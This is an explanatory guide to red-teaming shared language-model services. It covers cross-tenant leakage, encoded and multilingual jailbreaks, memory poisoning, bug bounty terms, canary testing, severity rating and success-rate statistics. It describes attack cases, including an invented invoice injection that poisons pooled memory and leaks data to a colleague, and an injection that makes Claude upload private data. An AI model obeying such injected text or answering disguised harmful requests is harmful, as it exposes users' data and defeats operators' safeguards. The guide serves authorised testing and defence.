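# Red-teaming deployed language models for cross-tenant leakage, encoded attacks, multilingual attacks and persistence

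## Shared AI services and the four weaknesses tested

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. Most people reach one through a service that many customers use at the same time, such as a chatbot, an office assistant, a coding tool, or a programming interface (API) on which other companies build their own products. Sharing makes these services cheap, but it also means that strangers' requests run through the same software, and sometimes the same stores of data, and that anyone with an account can try to get the model to do what its operator forbids.

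Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. A shared service needs separate tests for four weaknesses. One customer's data may reach another customer. Safeguards may fail when a harmful request arrives in an encoding such as Base64, which rewrites data as a string of mostly letters and digits. They may also fail when the request is in a language other than English. An instruction that an attacker plants in an assistant's memory may still affect its behaviour weeks later.

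### One request, from login to reply

Suppose Mira, an accountant, asks her company's AI assistant which of a supplier's invoices are still unpaid. Her login ties her to a tenant, which is a customer, either a person or an organisation, whose data the service must keep separate from other customers' data. In 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant built into Word and its other office programs, the tenant is the organisation with the subscription. Within that organisation, Copilot may fetch only what the signed-in user has permission to see. Testers therefore have two boundaries to test, one around the company and one around each employee. If a service is supposed to keep colleagues' data separate, a tester can treat each colleague as a tenant too. Cross-tenant leakage is any path by which one tenant learns about, receives or influences another tenant's data or session.

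Many products run on somebody else's model. Requests to the model may pass through a relay (or gateway), which forwards many customers' requests to model providers. OpenRouter, a commercial relay, reports 10 million users. Each customer logs in to the relay separately, but the relay often uses its own credential with the provider, so thousands of customers may look like one to the provider. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected five open-source relays to OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none used a separate provider credential for each customer by default.

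The next component is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of the company's Claude models, describes classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. When they blocked a request, the service notified the user and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who does not log which model replied can easily attribute one model's answer to another.

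The service also puts a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions for the application, before Mira's words. This prompt can change test results considerably. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai, improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the bare API. Results from the API alone are therefore weak evidence about the product, and vice versa.

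The model processes the system prompt, the conversation and any other material as a single sequence of text. The service may keep a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results so that the service can skip recomputing the opening part of a prompt it has already processed. Customers may share that cache without knowing it.

Answering Mira's question requires facts that were not in the model's training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software around the model searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Copilot does this before it calls the model. An agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can also call tools, for instance to search mail or change a ledger entry. The document search can leak private data. Many services use a vector index, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings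 lie close together. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) points out that if several tenants share one index, a customer can retrieve another tenant's private document by crafting a query that lies close to it in the index. This can happen even when the software works as designed.

Some assistants also have persistent memory, which is information they store and read back in later sessions. For example, an assistant might store Mira's preference for amounts in euros. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts persistent memory with short-term memory, which ends with the session. An assistant may write to persistent memory because somebody tells it to, or because the model itself selects something to keep. In memory poisoning, an attacker abuses this step to make the assistant store false information or instructions.

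Finally, the output reaches Mira, perhaps after another pass through a classifier. If the service is Copilot, it also adds the exchange to her chat history. The output can also be an action, such as sending an email or changing a record, which a tester who reads only the on-screen reply will miss.

### The user as attacker and the user as victim

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is the attacker, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in content the model reads while working for a user. In this case the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim.

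NIST distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker needs only the ability to send queries, while an injector needs control of a resource that the system will later read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and may never use the service directly. Injection works because the model takes in data and instructions through the same channel. In one of NIST's examples, an incoming message causes a model inside an email program to forward the user's mail to the attacker.

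People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that writers kept using the first term when they meant the second. Official vocabulary does not help much, since NIST also defines a "direct prompt injection", in which the user is the attacker, as in jailbreaking. The confusion has practical consequences. A filter on what Mira types does nothing about text inside an invoice, and an operator who suspends the account an injection came through punishes the victim. Practitioners seem to regard injection as the bigger worry, since it came first for the third year running in the 2026 list of language model risks from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still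 fairly few.

### What an ordinary test leaves out

The simplest safety test is a list of harmful requests in plain English, sent from one account in one sitting. It is a reasonable place to start, but however long the list, it cannot find any of the four weaknesses, because finding them requires a second account, encoded text, other languages and later sessions, respectively.

Testing the boundary between customers requires at least two accounts. With only one, the tester has no known data from a second tenant to look for, and if a stranger's data did appear, the tester would have trouble proving whose it was.

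An encoded attack is a harmful request written in a form that the model can read but safeguards may not recognise, such as Base64 or Morse code. NIST explains the weakness as "mismatched generalization", meaning that the input falls outside the model's safety training but within what it can understand. A model may be able to decode these forms even though nearly all the examples that trained it to refuse were in ordinary sentences. Refusing a request in plain text is therefore only weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request when encoded.

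NIST groups attacks in less common languages with encoded attacks, and the mechanism is probably much the same. They still need separate tests, because a request can lose its meaning in translation and someone has to be able to judge the reply. The gap also extends beyond low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models, to languages such as Italian. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), which studies Italian, argues that existing defences lack coverage across languages, and that the annotated examples needed to train good attack detectors are scarce or missing for most of them.

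Memory poisoning can carry an attack from one session into later ones. Dash and colleagues point out that a jailbreak or an ordinary injection must be in the model's input every time, whereas memory poisoning requires only one successful write. A test that covers only the session in which the write occurs will miss the damage, because it starts in later sessions.

The weaknesses can also combine, as in this invented case. Mira asks the assistant to summarize the supplier's latest invoice, which contains text that she cannot see but the assistant can read. The text causes the assistant to store a false office rule that letters to this supplier should mention its competitors' prices. Mira receives a correct summary and closes the window, but her company's assistant keeps one pool of memories for the whole finance department. Nine days later her colleague Tomas, who has never seen the invoice,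 asks for help with a routine letter to the supplier. The assistant retrieves the rule, looks up the competitors' prices in files that Tomas may open and Mira may not, and puts them in the draft. If Tomas sends the letter without reading it closely, the supplier will learn its competitors' prices.

Persistent memory carried the instruction from one session to the next, and the shared pool carried it from Mira to Tomas. No permission check failed, because Tomas is entitled to read his own files. A tester who examined only Mira's session, or who gave Tomas a clean memory, would have missed the problem.

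### Failures of the model and failures of the software around it

Different people would have to fix the failures in that case. The model treated text in an invoice as an instruction, which is a model failure. The memory software stored the result without checking where it came from, then supplied it to a different user. Those are infrastructure failures, and they would remain if the company switched to a better model.

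Pooled memory can cause problems even without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled a shared memory with 763 past logins from 99 simulated users and gave agents ordinary tasks. In their main set-up, retrieval brought up another user's login details for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. The agents seldom used them. One DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes read as accounts of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they read as facts about the current user. In a harsher test, the researchers removed the user's own login from memory and presented one other user's login as the current user's record. Each of the seven models then acted in the wrong person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

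When So and colleagues added the owner's name to otherwise identical notes, misuse by the agents fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. But the names did not keep other users' logins out of the prompt, and a wrong name restored much of the misuse. Across 54 setups of the shared store, the share of required apps with another user's login ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate partition for each user brought it to zero. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study, MemLeak, that traced disclosure between users to the same cause, a pooled search that returned other people's entries.

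*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure most clearly. The researchers tested llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own machines, with its option for saving conversations switched on. Two clients each had a valid key. One saved a conversation that contained a secret, and the other asked the server to restore it. The server restored it in all 200 trials, before any model had generated text, apparently because it checked that the key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to the key's holder. The researchers then had the model continue the restored conversation. It repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials: all 50 for Gemma, all 50 for Qwen, 25 of 50 for Nemotron and 1 of 50 for Phi-4. A tester who saw only Phi-4's replies would have put the leak rate at 2%, even though the server had given one client's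 conversation to another in every trial, a fault that more safety training for Phi-4 would not have fixed.

| Failure | Where it lies | What a fix would change |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies with an encoded or translated harmful request | Model and safeguard classifier | Training data; the classifier's threshold |
| The model obeys an instruction hidden in a document | Model, though software can limit the damage | Training; what the tools may do without approval |
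| A search returns another tenant's document | Retrieval software | A permission filter or a separate index |
| Customers merge into one identity behind a relay | Relay, and the separation the provider offers | Separate credentials, or a customer label that survives as far as the cache |

Memory poisoning does not fit neatly into either category. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses behind it: two in the model, two in the wording of the prompts that govern what to store, and five in the design of the system. An operator who buys the model from someone else can still fix most of them.

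The two kinds of repair also behave differently. A missing ownership check is a definite fault, and once a programmer adds the check, the same attack should fail every time. Repairing a model changes how likely an attack is to succeed. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on routine coding. In August 2026, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A safeguard classifier is part of the software around the main model, but it is itself a trained model, so its failures are also statistical. Each retuning is a reason to run the encoded and multilingual tests again.

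Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. That seems true of a missing check, but less true of data that the software has copied into many places. Ibrahim and colleagues ran twelve tenants in turn through one server, then searched its working memory and could still read prompts from eleven of them. A patch that wiped selected structures cut the number of readable copies from 110 to 78, but prompts from eleven of the twelve tenants remained.

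## Permission, test accounts and what counts as a failure

Ibrahim and colleagues could search a server's memory for other people's prompts because they ran the server and all twelve tenants themselves. On a live service, the same search would be an intrusion. Before sending the first request, testers of a live service therefore need to settle who must give permission, which accounts the test may touch, which version of the product it covers, what kind of attacker it imitates, and what result counts as a failure.

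### Who can give permission, and for what

A company can authorise testers by contract. Independent researchers mostly rely on a bug bounty, a programme in which a company publishes rules for testing its systems and pays for reported flaws. The rules often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows them.

Only a system's owner can authorise an attack on it. Mira's employer may authorise tests of its own documents, accounts and settings in Copilot, but not tests of Microsoft's other customers. Microsoft's testing rules apply to customers, the testers they hire and outside researchers. Since 2017 customers have not needed permission to test their own resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but they still have to follow the rules. A test that runs through a relay touches at least two companies' systems, so the tester has to follow each company's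 terms.

The large providers mostly keep jailbreaks out of their public bounties. OpenAI excludes them because, according to its security bounty rules, safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Anthropic's rules, dated May 2026, limit its public bounty to infrastructure and code and ask people to email jailbreaks instead. A 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excludes jailbreaks in the user's own session but includes prompt injections that affect a victim. Microsoft, by contrast, encourages testers to try to get past system prompt restrictions, as long as they stay inside their own tenant.

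Some companies pay for jailbreaks, but testers usually have to apply to take part. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across many harmful requests, against its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak. A tester who gets a model to answer a single harmful request by encoding or translating it may therefore earn nothing from either company, even if the weakness is real.

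Cross-tenant findings fit the ordinary bounties much better. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. One example of an exceptional finding, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, is a flaw that lets an attacker read other users' ChatGPT messages. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

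Memory poisoning can also qualify for a bounty. SecurityWeek reports that Google's bounty for AI products covers attacks that leak sensitive data without the user's approval and attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts injections that hijack a victim's agent, provided they work at least half the time.

Testing that is out of scope for a bounty may still be allowed. OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks under its security bounty, but its safe harbour covers research on model behaviour that follows the policy. Anthropic's safe harbour covers good-faith efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities, but the policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is less clear whether jailbreak testers are protected. Anthropic invites questions by email, and it is worth asking before testing.

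HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounties for other firms, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January to remove such doubt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, exempt it from some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues claims against them. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne notes that adopting it does not change a programme's scope, so testers still have to check which systems the programme lists.

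Safe harbours also differ in who decides what good faith means. Anthropic reserves that decision for itself. HackerOne argues that the organisation should not decide alone and should not withdraw protection afterwards. US researchers also have some protection from prosecution. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced about four years ago that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Companies can still close researchers' accounts, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) said that this threat was discouraging independent safety research.

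### Two accounts and a canary

Cross-tenant tests are lawful and harmless when every "victim" is a second account that the tester controls and every secret is a canary, a unique synthetic string whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. The tester plants the canary in account A and tries to obtain it from account B. If the attack works, it exposes only a string that the tester made up. Microsoft encourages people to create test accounts or trial tenants for this purpose. In their relay study, Sun and colleagues used only their own accounts, workspaces and teams as victims, and every target was a canary that gave access to nothing.

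A canary of 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a model will not produce it by luck. Each location should have its own canary, so that the string that turns up in account B shows whether the leak came from account A's uploaded file, chat history or memory. Putting each canary in a realistic document, such as an invoice, helps because a search tool may never retrieve a bare random string.

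Two precautions guard against false results. Account A must be able to retrieve its own canary, since otherwise B's failure to retrieve it may only mean that the service never stored the canary. The tester must also never type the canary into account B, because the model may repeat it.

The two accounts must also be separated by a boundary that the provider promises to enforce. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates prompt caches by organisation, while Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Two accounts in one OpenAI organisation may share a cache by design, so a cache hit between them is not a failure.

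If real data still appears, Microsoft tells testers to stop immediately, notify its security team, delete the data and mention the access in the report. OpenAI's instructions are nearly the same. Ory, which runs a shared login service, tells testers who find a cross-tenant problem to stop once they have a proof of concept. A single canary from account B is enough for a report.

Tests that write data need more care than tests that only read it. If a tester plants an instruction in a memory store that all customers turn out to share, the instruction may reach real people. It should be harmless, such as a request to end replies with an unusual phrase. The operator should first try it on a copy of the system with no real customers.

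Testing with two accounts cannot find every leak. Some leaks may occur only under heavy load, when a server mixes up simultaneous requests. Microsoft forbids automated tests that generate excessive traffic, and Anthropic has a similar rule, so outsiders can hardly look for these leaks and the operator has to test for them.

### Which configuration, and which attacker

Testers can send requests to the bare API, use the finished product or, with the provider's help, switch off the safeguard classifiers. A result from the bare API applies to developers who build on the model, but not to document search or memory that exists only in the finished product, so most leak and persistence tests have to use the product. A product test shows what customers face, but when an attack fails, the tester often cannot tell whether the model, the system prompt or a classifier stopped it.

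Testing with the classifiers off shows only what the model would do if a classifier missed the request. That helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it does not measure the service customers use. Ory refuses to disable its firewall or abuse detection for penetration tests, partly because all its tenants share them and partly because it believes an exception would invalidate the test. Anthropic avoids the problem by giving accepted participants in its jailbreak bounty free access to a version with the same model and classifiers as its latest live system.

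Testers also need to describe the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. Sun and colleagues assume an ordinary paying customer who can send requests, adapt them to earlier replies, and see usage counts, prices and response times. This attacker may know the public opening of a prompt but doesn't control the relay or how the provider assigns requests to machines. An attack that works for such a customer is more alarming than one that requires an employee's password. A failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker knew more and could do more.

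What the attacker obtains also limits the claim. Sun and colleagues distinguish three levels and give each observation the highest one that its evidence supports:

- Two customers end up with the same identity at the cache, though nobody has yet learned anything from it.
- An attacker who already has a text can find out whether some other customer recently sent it.
- An attacker can recover text that they did not have, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

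A report that jumps from the first level to "customers can read each other's prompts" claims far more than the tester has found.

The number of prompts an attacker may use matters just as much. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a full win required one prompt that got answers to all five safety questions, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. If nobody had won, OpenAI could have said that no participant found a single prompt that worked on all five questions, but the model might still have been vulnerable to an attacker who used a different prompt for each.

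### Writing the failure criterion

OpenAI's five-question rule is a good criterion because two people reading the same transcript would probably agree on whether the attack had succeeded. "The model behaved unsafely" is a poor criterion because it lets the tester decide what counts as unsafe after seeing the reply. The criterion needs to be worded separately for each of the four weaknesses. The numbers in these invented examples are choices that a tester would have to justify.

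| Weakness | Example of a failure | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant leakage | Account B obtains the exact canary from a file that only account A may open, at least once in 200 requests | A similar but wrong string |
| Encoded attack | The model refuses a request in plain English in all ten tries, but at least one of ten replies to the Base64 version contains three of the five points on a list fixed beforehand | Correct decoding followed by a refusal; a garbled answer |
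| Attack in another language | The model refuses the English request in all ten tries, but at least one of ten replies to the Swahili version meets the same list, and a fluent speaker confirms that the translation kept the meaning | A fluent answer to a different, harmless question |
| Memory poisoning | In new sessions a week later, the assistant follows the planted instruction in at least one of 20 ordinary tasks, while an identical account without the instruction never shows the same behaviour | Obedience only in the session where the tester planted it |

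The criteria for encoded and multilingual attacks both require testing the same request in plain English. If the model answers that version too, the encoding or translation didn't cause the failure, and the tester has found a different weakness. In memory tests, testers should record separately whether the assistant stored the instruction, retrieved it later and acted on it, because a fix at any of those points would prevent the harm.

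A single exposed canary is enough to fail a leak test, because a service that promises separation should never break it. Attacks on a model's judgement succeed at varying rates, and the rate that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time is sensible for sorting bounty reports but would be a poor safety standard, because it would exclude an injection that works one time in ten. An attacker who sends that injection in ten emails has about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

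### Rating how serious a failure is

A criterion settles whether a failure occurred, but an operator with forty findings also has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic published a draft scale for this in July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Quartz (2026) reports. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
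- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have the recipe.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

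The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Suppose a tester spends four months devising a cipher that gets a model to find serious new flaws that no other tool finds, in many kinds of software. Anyone who has the cipher can use it on the first try, but the tester has told only the provider. The finding scores high on capability gain, breadth and ease, but 0 on discoverability. If the cipher appears on a public forum, discoverability rises to its maximum although the model has not changed, so a non-disclosure agreement can keep a finding's score down.

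Now suppose another tester finds that a request in Amharic gets the model to locate one famous flaw, which every scanner already detects. Although the trick is public and works every time, the capability gain is 0, so the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic similarly says that a jailbreak revealing Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, assuming nothing else could find it then, but would score zero today. The rating is a fair measure of the harm so far, but closing the case would be a mistake because the same gap in Amharic might let through a much worse request.

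Anthropic designed the scale for cyber jailbreaks, and it works badly for leaks and memory failures. If account B can read account A's invoices, the attacker has gained no hacking expertise, so a literal reading gives a capability gain of 0 and a rating of "informational" for what may be a serious breach. Ease and discoverability carry over well enough. The other two axes need replacing with questions about the damage: how many tenants the attacker can reach, whether they can choose the victim, how sensitive the data is, whether they can alter it as well as read it, and how long the effect lasts. For poisoned memory, it also matters whether the operator can find and delete every copy.

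Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a related criticism that applies even when the scale is used as intended. The four axes leave out what data the model can reach and what it can do without supervision, so a jailbreak would get the same score on a customer-service chatbot as on an agent that controls a company's servers. Its author prefers OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project he or she helped found, which was then at version 0.8 and covers a wider range of AI weaknesses. Until one scale is generally accepted, testers would do better to report the facts behind a rating along with the rating.

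### Disclosure, disputes and retesting

The choice of programme determines what a tester may publish. OpenAI's security bounty requires confidentiality until the company agrees to release, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. Anthropic supports publication and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but researchers must wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for that. The private jailbreak programmes are stricter. Anthropic's requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google asks for reasonable notice but otherwise leaves the decision to the researcher. Its slogan, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, is "we buy bugs, not silence". Anyone who intends to publish should compare these terms before testing, because a signed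 agreement is hard to withdraw from.

A flaw in a relay or a shared component may affect several companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers who find such a flaw to report it to each company separately.

Companies and testers sometimes disagree about whether a finding is a flaw. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* describes a case involving Lovable, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI. A researcher said that anyone with a free account could read other users' source code, login credentials and chat histories, apparently because the service did not properly check who was asking. Someone had already reported the problem through HackerOne, but Lovable said the reviewers there did not escalate the report because they considered the visibility of some of the data intended behaviour.

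When the issue became public, Lovable first denied a data breach and pointed to the settings for public projects. It then conceded that its explanation had been inadequate. Users could reasonably have assumed, it said, that only their published applications were visible, not the chats behind them. It closed off access to the chats. The HackerOne reviewers may have applied the documented rules correctly, but those rules did not match what users expected.

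Testers can prevent some of these disputes by writing down, before the test, who should be able to see each kind of data and asking the operator to confirm the list. If the operator says that strangers may read project chats, both sides learn that they disagree before anyone has filed a report. A finding that leads only to clearer documentation may still help users, though Anthropic pays just $100 for one, at its discretion.

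Findings that involve both the model and the software around it are also easy to misclassify. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude read a user's private data and upload it to the researcher's Anthropic account. The upload succeeded because Anthropic's API was on the list of approved destinations. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability, but later acknowledged it. Reports like this should begin with the boundary that was crossed (data from account A arrived in account B) and then explain the model's part.

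After a repair, the tester should repeat the original attack in the same configuration but with new canaries, since copies of the old ones may survive in logs or caches and look like a fresh leak. The tester should also try close variants, because a fix may block only the exact example in the report. If the repair changed a classifier, the tester should also send harmless requests to check whether it now blocks too many of them.

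Permission can expire before the retest. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from its biological bounty after 27 July 2026 and kept only GPT-5.6, so a participant who wanted to recheck a GPT-5.5 finding in August would have needed new permission. Contracted testers can avoid this by including the retest in the original agreement. Everyone else should keep a dated copy of the rules and read the current version before retesting.

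## Attempts, success rates and grading

Even after testers define what counts as a failure, one test can produce very different success rates depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios, and a reader who sees only one rate will misjudge the system. In a test of Claude Fable 5.1 that Anthropic published in September 2026, 9% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 78% of the scenarios.

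### Three ways to count

A scenario is one test situation with one goal for the attacker, such as getting a coding agent to send a password file to a stranger. An attempt is one try at that goal. The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Success within k attempts is the scenario-level rate when the attacker gets k attempts at each scenario. Because the scenario-level rate depends on the number of attempts allowed, it means little unless the tester also states that number.

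Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of five scenarios. Eight succeed in one scenario, two in another and none in the other three. The attempt-level rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the scenario-level rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. An attacker limited to three of the ten attempts on each scenario, picked at random, would break about 31% of the scenarios on average. Testers can calculate the rate for fewer attempts later if they keep the result of every attempt, but not if they record only whether each scenario eventually broke.

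Many reports give only the attempt-level rate, and readers then want to know what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

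This formula gives the 65% chance for the injection sent in ten emails. It assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, whatever the scenario. Real tests often violate both assumptions.

### The formula and the Shade results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has enough detail to check the formula. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran its automated attacker, Shade, against coding agents. Shade tried to plant instructions in material the agents would read, and it had 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan ran the test with and without prompt injection probes, an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

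Without probes, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With k = 200, the formula gives each scenario a nearly 100% chance of breaking, but only 31 of the 40 broke. With probes, the success rate fell to 2.05%. The formula then predicts about 39 broken scenarios, but only 18 broke. Other Claude models show the same pattern.

| Model, with thinking on | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Broken scenarios predicted (of 40) | Scenarios that broke |
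|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | Off | 9.70% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5 | On | 2.42% | 40 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

The formula fails because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Nine scenarios were never broken in 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes, so every success came from the other 31, where the average success rate was about 12%. For example, if all 40 scenarios had a 5% chance of breaking per attempt, 200 attempts would almost certainly break every one. If four had a 50% chance and the other 36 had none, the attempt-level rate would still be 5%, but only those four would break.

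Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a version of the formula in which P, the chance of a safe reply, differs from prompt to prompt. The chance of k safe replies in a row is P^k for each prompt, so the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − E[P^k], where E is the average over all prompts. The average of P^k is never smaller than the k-th power of the average P, because the safest prompts dominate it when k is large. The simple formula therefore tends to overpredict success when used with a pooled rate, as it does in every row of the table.

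How fast success grows with more attempts depends on the hardest prompts. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts shrinks slowly, as a power of k, if some prompts almost always get a safe reply, but exponentially if even the safest prompt has a real chance of getting an unsafe one. Halder and colleagues saw exponential decline in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, under an attack that adds machine-chosen text to each request. Even the model's safest prompts got a safe reply only about 90% of the time under this attack. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slower, power-law decline under attack.

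An older Claude result also seems to follow the slow pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The simple formula, applied to the one-attempt rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high. Testers who need the success rate for 100 attempts should therefore measure it directly.

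The more useful rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Somebody who emails a single malicious invoice to Mira's company gets one, so the attempt-level rate is the better guide. The scenario-level rate matters more if the attacker can practise on their own account until an attack works. In the Shade test, the probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 but protected only 13 of the 31 vulnerable scenarios. A report should give both rates, along with the budget.

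### What zero successes shows

The 9.26% figure mostly reflects the older Opus 4.8, which supplied 95% of the valid responses because Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier kept diverting requests to it. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks among them succeeded.

An attack that fails in all n attempts may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper 95% bound, because at any higher rate, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For 369 requests, the bound is about 0.8%.

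The same calculation applies to the nine scenarios where no attack succeeded. Zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with another 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the n trials are independent. Two hundred attempts on one scenario share the same files, tools and goal, so they reveal little about a new scenario. In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic allowed ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. The bound is 0.27% if n is the 1,100 attempts and 2.7% if n is the 110 scenarios. The larger figure is a better guide to the risk in a new scenario, though it assumes the 110 are typical. The 369 requests have a similar problem, because the classifier decided which ones Fable 5.1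 would answer and may have diverted the most dangerous.

The same caution applies to small differences between low rates. In Shade's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 had two failures in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 had five. Anthropic rightly treats that gap as noise. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 without thinking did slightly worse with the probes on (0.20%) than with them off (0.15%), a difference of about four successful attacks in 8,000 attempts.

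An attacker who adapts is a more serious problem, because the bound assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. The browser attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. Zero successes on Fable 5.1 therefore limits the success rate of those attacks only. Someone who studied Fable 5.1 for a week might write an attack that works more often, and running the old attacks another 10,000 times would not rule that out.

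### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test replays a list of known attacks. It takes little effort to run and repeat, and is good for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. An adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference adapting makes by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

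The researchers used four attack methods. One used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third produced new prompts from the most successful earlier ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated methods repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the best candidates. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

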